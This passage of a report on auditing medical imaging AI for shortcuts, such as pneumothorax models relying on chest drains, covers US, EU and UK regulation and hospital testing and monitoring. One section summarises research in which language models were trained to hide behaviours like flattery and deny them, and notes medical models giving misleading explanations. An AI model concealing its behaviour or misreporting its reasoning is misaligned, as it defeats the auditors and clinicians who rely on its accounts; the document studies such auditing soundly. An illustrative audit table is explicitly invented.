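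The FDA wants manufacturers to keep test data away from developers and to fix the analysis plan before the study begins. If an auditor finds a shortcut by examining the test images and then helps correct the model, those images are no longer independent evidence. The internal search should therefore use development data, and its findings should help determine which subgroups the analysis plan includes. A manufacturer with an unusual method can ask the FDA for feedback before submitting.

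### Generative devices in the United States

The FDA has no separate policy on generative devices. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and stressed that this was neither draft nor final guidance. The agency is considering a "competency-based approach" similar to how doctors are evaluated, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Nobody can test a doctor, or a device that accepts any question, on every possible case.

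Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by a consultancy that helps companies obtain authorization, lists ten elements that manufacturers might test. Two are relevant to shortcuts. Robustness tests would include paraphrased questions, which could reveal answers that change with the wording. Subgroup tests would cover demographics, dialects, accents and literacy. The listed subgroups do not include scanners or treatments, so a model that relies on chest drains could do well on these tests.

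Manufacturers would then confirm the results in clinical settings. The options range from a retrospective study of real patients' data to a prospective trial. They include shadow deployment, in which the device runs on current patients' data but the people treating them don't see its output. If enough of those patients have an untreated pneumothorax, this could expose a drain shortcut without risk to patients.

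Many generative devices will use another company's model, whose weights the manufacturer may never see. The manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, not the underlying model on its own, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The model's developer could voluntarily file confidential information with the FDA, and manufacturers could refer to it with permission. Innolitics reports that the suggested contents of this filing include the architecture, the origin of the training data, known failures in healthcare and results for subgroups.

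The developer could add internal audit results to this file, although the FDA has not suggested it. This would help a manufacturer that cannot run such an audit itself. But the file would not authorize any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and the manufacturer would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective.

The comment period ended on October 19. Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years, although Taylor reports that the FDA's priorities for the coming year also include drafting guidance on generative AI.

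### The European Union

Medical AI devices in the European Union fall under two laws. The Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence of safety and performance, and independent organizations called notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk devices. The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, this category includes AI medical devices, except for a narrow group that manufacturers may certify themselves.

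The high-risk duties do not apply to medical devices yet. A regulation published in July 2026 postponed them to August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The main ones would give a shortcut audit several possible uses:

| Article of the AI Act | Duty | Possible use of a shortcut audit |
|---|---|---|
| 10, data governance | Examine the data for biases that could affect people's health or safety | Identify confounds such as drains and scanners |
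| 11, technical documentation | Document the design, data and tests | Record which cues the auditor tested and how |
| 13, transparency | Enable users to interpret the output and know the system's limits | Name the patients for whom the output is unreliable |
| 14, human oversight | Let people understand the system's limits and override it | Show staff when to distrust an answer |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | Achieve an appropriate and consistent level of both | Report tests on subgroups and edited images |

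A hospital that uses the device is a "deployer". Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, to assign competent people to oversee the system, and to monitor how it works. Where the hospital controls the input data, it must also make sure the data are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose.

Annex VII of the act does allow a notified body to request access to the trained model, including its parameters, but only after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of checking whether the system complies. An assessor could use this access to search for a drain feature, but the act doesn't require anyone to do so.

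Checking for bias may require sensitive data, such as patients' race or health records. A new article, 4a, lets companies process this data to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and when synthetic or anonymized data would not be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. Cuatrecasas notes that the article does not itself create a duty to look for bias. The deletion rule could make it harder to repeat a subgroup test on the same patients after an update.

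A manufacturer that lawfully sells a device model before August 2028 can keep selling it without meeting the new duties unless the design changes significantly, in which case all of them apply. Retraining the AI model to remove a shortcut might count as a significant change, which would give the manufacturer a reason to leave an old shortcut in place.

These rules may change again. Trade associations wanted medical devices to follow only the medical device regulation. One of them, MedTech Europe, acknowledged that the compromise legislators reached in May 2026 kept both the device and AI requirements. The European Commission's health department had separately proposed taking AI medical devices out of the high-risk rules, unless the Commission later brought them back in. *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*, by the certification company DQS, described that proposal as still under negotiation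 months before the July regulation.

### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies regulations from 2002 that contain no specific rules for AI. In 2022, the agency published a work program that included an interpretability project called Glass Box, for which it planned guidance rather than a duty to inspect models.

In 2024 the MHRA opened the AI Airlock, in which manufacturers work with the regulator and the health service to find out what evidence new kinds of AI device need. Taking part is not approval. In September 2025 the agency launched a national commission to advise on a new framework, with recommendations due in 2026.

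The Airlock would be a good place to run the blind test of auditors outlined earlier. A regulator could supply models with and without planted shortcuts and measure what internal access adds before it asks any manufacturer to pay for an internal audit.

### Adding hazards to the risk analysis

Manufacturers could already use internal evidence in their risk analysis, which lists what could go wrong, how much harm it could do and how to control it. For the drain shortcut, the hazard is that the model misses an untreated pneumothorax because the image shows no drain, and the patient goes without treatment. The manufacturer might respond by retraining the model and testing it on untreated patients.

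Searching inside the model may reveal hazards that people wouldn't think to list. In the Goodfire experiment, the search with a general prompt found ECG leads, burned-in text and image borders as well as drains. A manufacturer could list each as a possible hazard and test it.

A search that finds no shortcuts is harder to use. Nobody has measured how often current tools miss a shortcut in a medical VLM, so a manufacturer's statement that it looked inside the model and found none gives an assessor no basis for lowering the estimated risk. There is also no agreed standard for the search. One company might examine 100 features at a single layer, while another examines 10,000 at every layer and controls for chance findings, and both could report that they found no shortcuts.

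Regulators could address this by accepting internal evidence as a reason to list a hazard, but accepting only tests of the model's answers, on enough relevant patients, as a reason to remove one.

Leaving searches voluntary also gives companies a reason not to look for shortcuts. A company that looks will have a longer list of hazards than a competitor that doesn't, and may face more questions. Regulators could reduce this problem by asking all manufacturers which confounds they considered and how they tested for them, without requiring them to use internal inspection tools.

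### Deciding which subgroups to test

Internal evidence could also give a regulator a reason to demand a particular subgroup test. The FDA can ask for additional information while it reviews a submission. If an auditor found that a feature for catheters strongly affected the pneumothorax answer, the agency could ask for the model's sensitivity in patients without drains and its false alarm rate in patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax. It could also require enough patients in each group to estimate these rates precisely, even though the manufacturer makes no claim about either group.

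This is a modest use of internal tools, because the decision would still depend on how the model performs. A wrong lead would waste time and money but would not keep a good device off the market.

The audit could still require many patients and a lot of labeling. Detecting a drop in sensitivity from 85% to 70% takes 205 diseased patients in each of two groups when the auditor tests ten cues at once. If every cue needed its own patients, the ten tests would require 4,100 patients. One patient can count toward several tests, but somebody has to label every image for every cue. Features that match a concept only by chance would add to this work, and the experiments with partly random autoencoders suggest there could be many.

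Regulators should expect evidence that the model relies on a suspected cue, not just a feature with a suspicious label. The auditor should first test for this reliance by intervening on the feature or the image. If the model does rely on the cue, the auditor should then run a full subgroup test for it.

Manufacturers may fairly object that this approach penalizes those who open their models to inspection, since a regulator cannot ask about features in a model that nobody has inspected. But the findings also apply to other devices. Once an auditor has shown that one pneumothorax model relies on chest drains, a regulator can ask every manufacturer of such a model for the same test, whether or not its weights are open to inspection.

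### Checking a model after an update

A third use is in updates to a device. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer does not need a new application for each change it covers (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The agency issued final guidance on these plans in August 2025, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*.

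An update can introduce a shortcut without lowering the overall score. Suppose a manufacturer adds images from a hospital where one scanner serves the sickest patients. The new model may start to use the scanner's signature and do better on a test set with the same confound. Comparing the two versions' features, or their responses to edited images, might reveal the change. It would also reduce the need to reuse the same test patients. Each reuse makes the test set less independent, because developers learn from the results.

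However, internal measurements make poor pass/fail criteria. As the earlier attempts at correction showed, an internal measure can fall to zero while the model still relies on the cue. Many features may also change in a retrained model that works just as well as before, and the resulting false alarm could delay a useful update.

The plan could instead use internal evidence to trigger additional testing. The manufacturer would set the required performance for each important subgroup in advance, including patients without drains, and every update would have to meet it. If the internal comparison showed a new cue or a stronger effect from an old one, the manufacturer would have to run an additional test before release. If it showed neither, the manufacturer would still have to run all the other tests in the plan.

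This works only for companies that control their model. If a device uses another company's model over the internet, the supplier may change it without notice. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks how manufacturers should handle such updates. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. A contract could require notice of every change and access to the old version during testing. The manufacturer could then repeat its outside tests even if it cannot inspect the new weights.

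### Should performance on patients decide?

Many people in medicine would say that this internal evidence should not affect approval. The ethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have long used effective treatments without knowing how they work, and that accuracy can matter more than explanation. In 2021 Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that current explanation methods give false hope of explaining individual decisions, and recommended thorough validation instead. Oakden-Rayner had led the original study of the drain shortcut.

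The argument is strong because patients benefit from a model's correct answers rather than from interpretable features. A model may work well for everyone despite strange features or fail despite sensible ones. A performance study also measures the combined effect of all the cues a model uses, including those that no tool can identify.

The usual reply is that performance data cannot reveal a confound that nobody recorded. Suppose that 80% of the pneumothoraces in a test set have a drain, as in the original study, and that a model detects 95% of these but only 50% of the others. Its overall sensitivity is

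0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%.

If drains are equally common in men and women, in every age group and on every scanner, all of these subgroups will also show about 86%. The submission will look consistent, and nothing in it will suggest looking at drains. But in an emergency department where only 10% of the patients have a drain, sensitivity will be

0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 50% = 54.5%.

Defenders of validation can reasonably reply that a study in that emergency department would have measured the 54.5% directly, even if nobody had thought of drains. On this view, the mistake was testing on the wrong patients, and the remedy is a more representative study instead of a search through the model's features.

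A representative study can't fully settle the matter, because patients and equipment will change after approval. According to Medical Device Network, the FDA has noted that many AI devices are evaluated mainly with retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict how the devices will behave in changing conditions. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks whether more monitoring after approval could justify accepting more uncertainty before it. Innolitics supports this trade-off, arguing that a study before approval covers only one version of the model and one group of patients.

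But monitoring detects a shortcut only after the model has failed on patients, and the failure can go unnoticed in an average for a long time. If sensitivity falls from 85% to 50% in a new unit that accounts for a tenth of the pneumothoraces, overall sensitivity drops by only 3.5 percentage points. Detecting a drop of that size would take about 1,800 cases before the change and 1,800 after it, by the formula used earlier for subgroup tests.

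Internal inspection might have identified the cue before any of those patients arrived, but it might also have missed it, so it cannot replace the study or the monitoring. Regulators should base approval on performance and use internal evidence to help decide what performance to measure. A regulator that suspects a drain shortcut should accept good results from enough untreated patients, even if nobody has looked inside the model. It should not accept a search of the model's features that finds no shortcut as a substitute for those results.

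## What a hospital can ask for, test and monitor

A hospital committee deciding whether to switch on a pneumothorax tool usually has the vendor's documents, a trial version of the software and its own archive of radiographs. It rarely has the weights of a commercial model, so it can't train probes or search for features itself. The vendor has to do that work or let an independent auditor do it.

### How much access an audit needs

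*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. The last column of the table applies these distinctions to shortcuts.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Use in a shortcut audit |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to chosen inputs | Subgroup tests, swapped and edited images |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities | AUROC, small changes in score after an edit |
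| White-box | Weights and activations | Probes, feature searches, interventions |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, documents, the developer's own tests | How strongly a drain or scanner predicted the disease in training |

They argue that black-box access is too limited because nobody can try every input, and the result depends on which inputs the auditor chooses. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the answers to those cases without correcting the fault. Internal evidence could sometimes help show that a fault is absent. For example, if no classifier could predict from a language model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the model would be unlikely to adapt its answers to the user's politics. Few medical models would pass such a test, since image encoders often represent the scanner used and the patient's sex, whether or not the diagnosis depends on them.

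Later experiments weaken the case for white-box access. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained each of 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, and not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses. With an ordinary chat interface, the guesses included the right behavior in 35.5% of runs. The best black-box tool, which used a second model to write many texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. In one group of easier-to-audit models, internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit in any group, and one method of altering activations lowered overall success to 22.3%.

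But these were text models, whose hidden behaviors could show in what they wrote. A VLM that relies on chest drains may be unable to report this, no matter how an auditor asks. *Pando* (2026) compared internal tools with questioning alone. Questioning did at least as well as every internal method when models explained their decisions faithfully, but gradient-based estimates helped when the explanations were missing or misleading. Medical VLMs seem closer to the second case, since they can produce explanations that deny a visible pneumothorax in confident anatomical language.

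*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit. For a hospital, this means the right to run its own images through the product in bulk. The hospital should also ask for the model's scores, because it can't calculate an AUROC if the product displays only "pneumothorax suspected". Next, it should request a summary of the training data. If most of the pneumothorax images came from one hospital or showed a drain, the committee has reason to suspect that the model relies on those cues, even without inspecting its internals.

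### Inspecting a model without copying it

Casper and colleagues describe several safeguards for vendors who fear that an auditor will leak their model. The vendor can provide an interface through which auditors analyze the weights but cannot copy them. Auditors can also develop their tests on a mock model, which the vendor then replaces with the real one. Or they can work in a secure room at the vendor's offices, under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors.

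*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the tests inside secure hardware that keeps the weights hidden. The hardware produces a proof that ties the results to the exact model, data and test code by their hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters a file. A hospital could compare the model's hash in the report with that of the version it is about to install. The design still relies on ordinary processors, which slow the tests down. The proof also shows only which model the auditor tested, not whether the test was good.

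Such safeguards don't oblige a vendor to cooperate. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that even outside evaluators of leading AI companies usually get limited access, information and time. Casper and colleagues expect developers to keep restricting access unless the law requires otherwise. A single hospital has little leverage, so hospitals that buy together are more likely to obtain an audit.

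Open-weight models avoid this problem because a hospital or university can download one, such as MedGemma, and apply all the internal methods described in earlier sections. But a vendor that builds a product on MedGemma may train it further, so an audit of the public weights doesn't cover the product. A hospital that deploys the public model on its own has no vendor to share the work. The American College of Radiology and a society for imaging informatics approved the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* in May 2026. It recommends extra oversight for locally developed and generative tools that the FDA does not regulate, including VLMs.

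### What the audit report should contain

Casper and colleagues conclude that interpreting an audit properly requires knowing what access the auditors had and which methods they used. A useful report therefore describes how the auditors looked for shortcuts as well as what they found. This example is invented, including the product.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Tool P, version 4.1, a VLM that answers whether a chest radiograph shows a pneumothorax; hash supplied |
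| Auditor and access | University team paid by the vendor; three weeks with the weights at the vendor's offices; no training reports |
| Layers inspected | Probes at 4 of 24 image-encoder blocks and 3 of 34 language-model layers; sparse autoencoder at language-model layer 17 only |
| Suspects tested | Drain, ECG leads, side marker, scanner maker, wording of the question |
| Features flagged | 7 of 16,384: three for drains, two for ECG leads, one for a side marker, one unlabeled but linked to the scanner maker |
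| Check for missed features | 200 unflagged features reviewed at random; 1 looked suspicious |
| Image edits | In 117 detected pneumothoraces with a drain, erasing the drain changed the answer to no in 29 (25%); a harmless edit of the same size did so in 4 (3%) |
| Changes to activations | In the same 117 images, removing the three drain features changed 21 answers (18%); removing random features changed 3 (3%) |
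| Sensitivity | 117 of 130 with a drain (90%); 91 of 130 without (70%) |
| False alarms | 24 of 120 with a drain (20%); 15 of 300 without (5%) |
| Not examined | Children, images from mobile machines, questions in Spanish, features at other layers |

Erasing the drain from the image changed far more of Tool P's answers than the harmless edit did, so Tool P relies on drains. Removing the model's internal drain features had a smaller effect, so some of the drain signal probably affects the answer through other parts of the model.

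The random check found one suspicious feature in 200, which suggests that the search missed about 80 among the 16,377 features the auditor did not flag. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only one case, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 450.

The committee should also recalculate the headline sensitivity for its own patients. Tool P found 208 of the 260 pneumothoraces, a sensitivity of 80%, which would fall to 72% in an emergency department where only a tenth of pneumothorax patients have a drain.

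### Running the tool silently

*Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025), a framework for radiology departments, starts with offline tests of an AI tool on the hospital's own stored images. The hospital can then run the tool silently on new patients, as in the shadow deployment described earlier.

*The silent trial* shows why this second step matters, using a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. When the team ran the model silently on new patients, its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than chance. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was obstructed, and their images were in a different format. After the team corrected these problems, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.91 in two further silent datasets. The model may have been using the kidney's side or the image format as a shortcut, but a new format can also make images hard to read for a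 model that doesn't rely on shortcuts.

Before starting, the committee should fix the tool's version and threshold. The software then stores its answers outside the medical record. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* also calls for ethics review, subgroup checks and tests on difficult images, such as those with severe metal artifacts. The committee should decide in advance who will act if the tool finds a collapsed lung that the doctors missed.

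Silent testing has no standard method. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on deployed clinical AI, found that practice varies widely, so a vendor's statement that a tool "passed a silent trial" means little without the protocol.

The features flagged by the audit determine which subgroups the hospital tests. For Tool P, the hospital would compare results for patients with and without drains, separately for those with and without a pneumothorax, and do the same for ECG leads, side markers and scanner makers. It should add groups that the audit left out, such as patients imaged with mobile machines.

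How long this takes depends on how often the hospital sees uncommon cases. The earlier sample-size example required 121 pneumothoraces without a drain. A hospital with 300 pneumothorax radiographs a year, 30% of them without a drain, would collect that many in 16 months, while one with 60 a year and the same share would need almost seven years. The hospital can use stored cases for most of the subgroup test, then run the tool silently for a few weeks to check whether live images reach it intact and receive similar scores.

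Each case also needs a correct diagnosis. Extracting diagnoses from radiology reports with a language model saves time but adds errors. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) used nine language models to identify bleeding in the skull from the reports on 29,766 head CT scans, and the best two had an AUROC of only 0.78. A radiologist should therefore check the diagnosis and whether a drain is present by eye, at least for the subgroup cases.

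### Signing off

The American College of Radiology recommends that an AI governance group, including at least one imaging physician, agree on performance criteria before local testing begins. Members with a conflict of interest should step aside, and the group should record in its minutes any risks it accepts and the conditions for withdrawing the tool.

The criteria should allow for chance. If the committee requires a measured sensitivity of at least 80% in patients without drains, a tool whose true sensitivity is 75% could pass by luck. The committee could instead require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be at least 75%. With 121 patients, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so the tool would have to detect at least 100 of the patients (83%).

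The committee should write a similar criterion for false alarms in patients with a drain but no pneumothorax, and name the person who can switch the tool off, so that staff who notice a problem at night know whom to call.

### Monitoring after a change

A local test covers one version of the model on one set of machines. The practice parameter advises manufacturers to tell customers before deploying a new version and to report changes in subgroup performance. The hospital can then run both versions on the same stored radiographs and have a radiologist review every answer that changed.

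Stored images can't show how the tool will handle a new scanner. The hospital should return to silent running for images from that scanner, while continuing to use the tool as normal on the others. It should also return to silent running for images taken with a new protocol, such as a different exposure setting.

Some warning signs appear before anyone has confirmed a diagnosis. Suppose a tool normally flags 8% of radiographs but flags 42 of the first 300 from a new scanner, instead of the expected 24. The difference is almost four standard deviations, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Someone should look at the flagged images that week, although the new scanner may simply serve sicker patients.

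For routine monitoring, hospitals can join Assess-AI, a registry run by the American College of Radiology. It compares a tool's answers with labels that a language model extracts from radiology reports. The college says it covers pneumothorax and shows each site how its results compare with national figures. According to the college's *Assess-AI* page, the registry also tracks imaging equipment, protocols and software versions. Changes in these are the most likely to expose a scanner shortcut.

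Agreement with reports can overstate how well a tool works. Once radiologists see its answers, they may miss the same pneumothoraces as the tool, and the registry would count these cases as agreement. The hospital should have someone reread a random sample of radiographs without seeing the tool's answer or the report.

### An alarm based on features

A feature monitor would record how strongly the flagged features inside the model activate on each radiograph and raise an alarm if the pattern changed. The hospital doesn't need the model's weights for this, but the vendor has to build the monitor and export the feature values.

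Suppose that Tool P's drain features are active in 10% of radiographs, and the hospital takes 400 radiographs a week. The weekly share then has a standard deviation of

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) = 0.015,

or 1.5 percentage points. With alarm limits three standard deviations from the average, the normal range is 5.5% to 14.5%. If a new type of oxygen tubing activates the drain features and the share rises to 18%, the alarm will probably sound within a week. A radiologist could then look at the images responsible and discover the tubing. Monitoring sensitivity alone could take months, because the hospital would have to wait for enough patients with confirmed pneumothoraces.

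Monitoring too many features would produce too many false alarms. With limits at three standard deviations, a stable feature gives a false alarm in about 0.27% of weeks. For 200 independent features, that is about 28 false alarms a year. Widening the limits to four standard deviations reduces this to less than one a year. A rise to 18% would still exceed the new upper limit of 16%.

An alarm means that the images or the model's responses have changed, but the answers may still be right. For example, if the hospital opens a chest surgery ward, the drain features will correctly become more active. The monitor can also miss a shortcut if the auditor found no feature for it.

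A hospital that tries a feature monitor should treat it as an experiment and run it alongside ordinary monitoring. The practice parameter does not recommend feature monitors, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found limited direct evidence of how organizations monitor AI models by any method in routine practice.

### Current guidance and how many hospitals test

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, companies and patient groups, released *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* on September 17, 2025 (CHAI, 2025). The guidance advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and checked it for bias, and whether they will validate it on a sample that represents local patients. It also recommends checking tools more often if they influence clinical decisions, and reporting AI-related safety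 events confidentially to an independent organization. These reports could help other hospitals learn of a shortcut that one hospital has found.

The guidance is voluntary. CHAI (2026) followed it with more detailed playbooks in May 2026, and the Joint Commission launched a certification program shortly afterwards. The program certifies a hospital's procedures rather than individual AI tools (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*), so a certified hospital may still be using a model with a shortcut. The American College of Radiology has its own recognition program for imaging departments and expects to approve formal accreditation in spring 2027, according to AuntMinnie's *SIIM*.

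Neither the joint guidance nor the practice parameter calls for hospitals to obtain an internal audit. The joint guidance suggests reserving a right to audit vendors, but only to check how they use the hospital's data. A hospital that wants an audit of the model has to add that to the contract. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) contains vendor questions and sample contract language that could serve as a starting point. European hospitals also have the legal duties of deployers described earlier.

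Most US hospitals report some local testing, at least of software that predicts risks from health records. In a survey by ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology policy office, 71% of hospitals used such software in 2024. These are the shares of the users that tested it:

| Type of check | Any models (%) | All or most models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82 | 71 |
| Bias | 74 | 57 |

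In addition, 79% evaluated or monitored at least some models after introducing them. ASTP did not ask about imaging tools or shortcuts, and only 51% of hospitals responded.

A study described by the University of Minnesota reported lower figures for 2023, with 61% of hospitals testing accuracy and 44% testing bias. In ASTP's 2023 data, similar shares of hospitals tested all or most of their models for accuracy (63%) and bias (44%), so the difference from the 2024 totals seems to come mostly from how the researchers counted.

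### Cost and small hospitals

Local testing mainly requires staff time. For example, labeling 242 pneumothorax radiographs and 600 controls for the disease and for devices would take roughly 28 hours at two minutes per image, or 56 hours in total if two readers label every image. An internal audit might take 500 hours, but the vendor needs only one per version. If 100 hospitals use the model, that is five hours per hospital, so it makes more sense for the vendor to pay for the audit and include the cost in the price.

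Small hospitals have fewer resources for either. CHCANYS, an association of community health centers in New York State, says their difficulties include limited IT, overstretched compliance staff and little bargaining power with vendors. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that local testing was less common at hospitals with lower profit margins and at those outside larger health systems. Hospitals that bought their models tested them less often than those that built their own, although buyers have more reason to test because they know less about the training data.

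Small hospitals can share the work. The practice parameter allows regional groups to fill some of the necessary roles, and several hospitals could pool their pneumothorax cases. They should compare patients within each hospital before combining the results, because a model can raise its pooled AUROC by recognizing which hospital an image came from. A small hospital can also ask the vendor for results from a site with the same scanners and similar patients.

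If none of this yields enough cases of untreated pneumothorax, the hospital should not let a negative answer from the tool influence care. For example, doctors should not use a negative answer as a reason to send a patient home or move a radiograph down the reading list.

### Making the decision

In the table below, good local performance means that the tool met the committee's criteria in every important subgroup, including those suggested by the audit, and that each subgroup had enough patients.

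| | Good local performance | Poor local performance |
|---|---|---|
| Clean internal audit | Switch on, with ordinary monitoring | Keep off; check the labels and image transfer, then look for a cue that the audit missed |
| Flagged internal audit | Switch on; monitor the flagged cue and repeat its subgroup test after every relevant change | Keep off; send the findings to the vendor, and test any correction or restriction on new patients |

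The most contentious case is a tool that performs well but has been flagged for responding to chest drains. If it detects enough pneumothoraces in patients without drains and raises few false alarms in patients with drains, rejecting it would deprive patients of a useful tool, though some committee members may still not want to use it. The flag is still a reason to prefer an unflagged product that performs equally well.

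If a tool performs poorly, the hospital should keep it off until it passes performance testing, even if an audit finds no hidden shortcuts. The vendor may blame difficult images or bad labels, and the hospital should check both while the tool stays off.

If Tool P's sensitivity is again about 70% in the hospital's own patients without a drain, it fails the criterion and belongs in the bottom right cell. Lowering its threshold might raise the sensitivity but would also cause more false alarms. The hospital would need to test the new setting on other patients before using it.

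When a product comes without an internal audit, the committee can use the top row, because a clean audit would have added little reassurance. It should then base its subgroups on published shortcuts and on what the hospital's radiographers know about its machines and patients.
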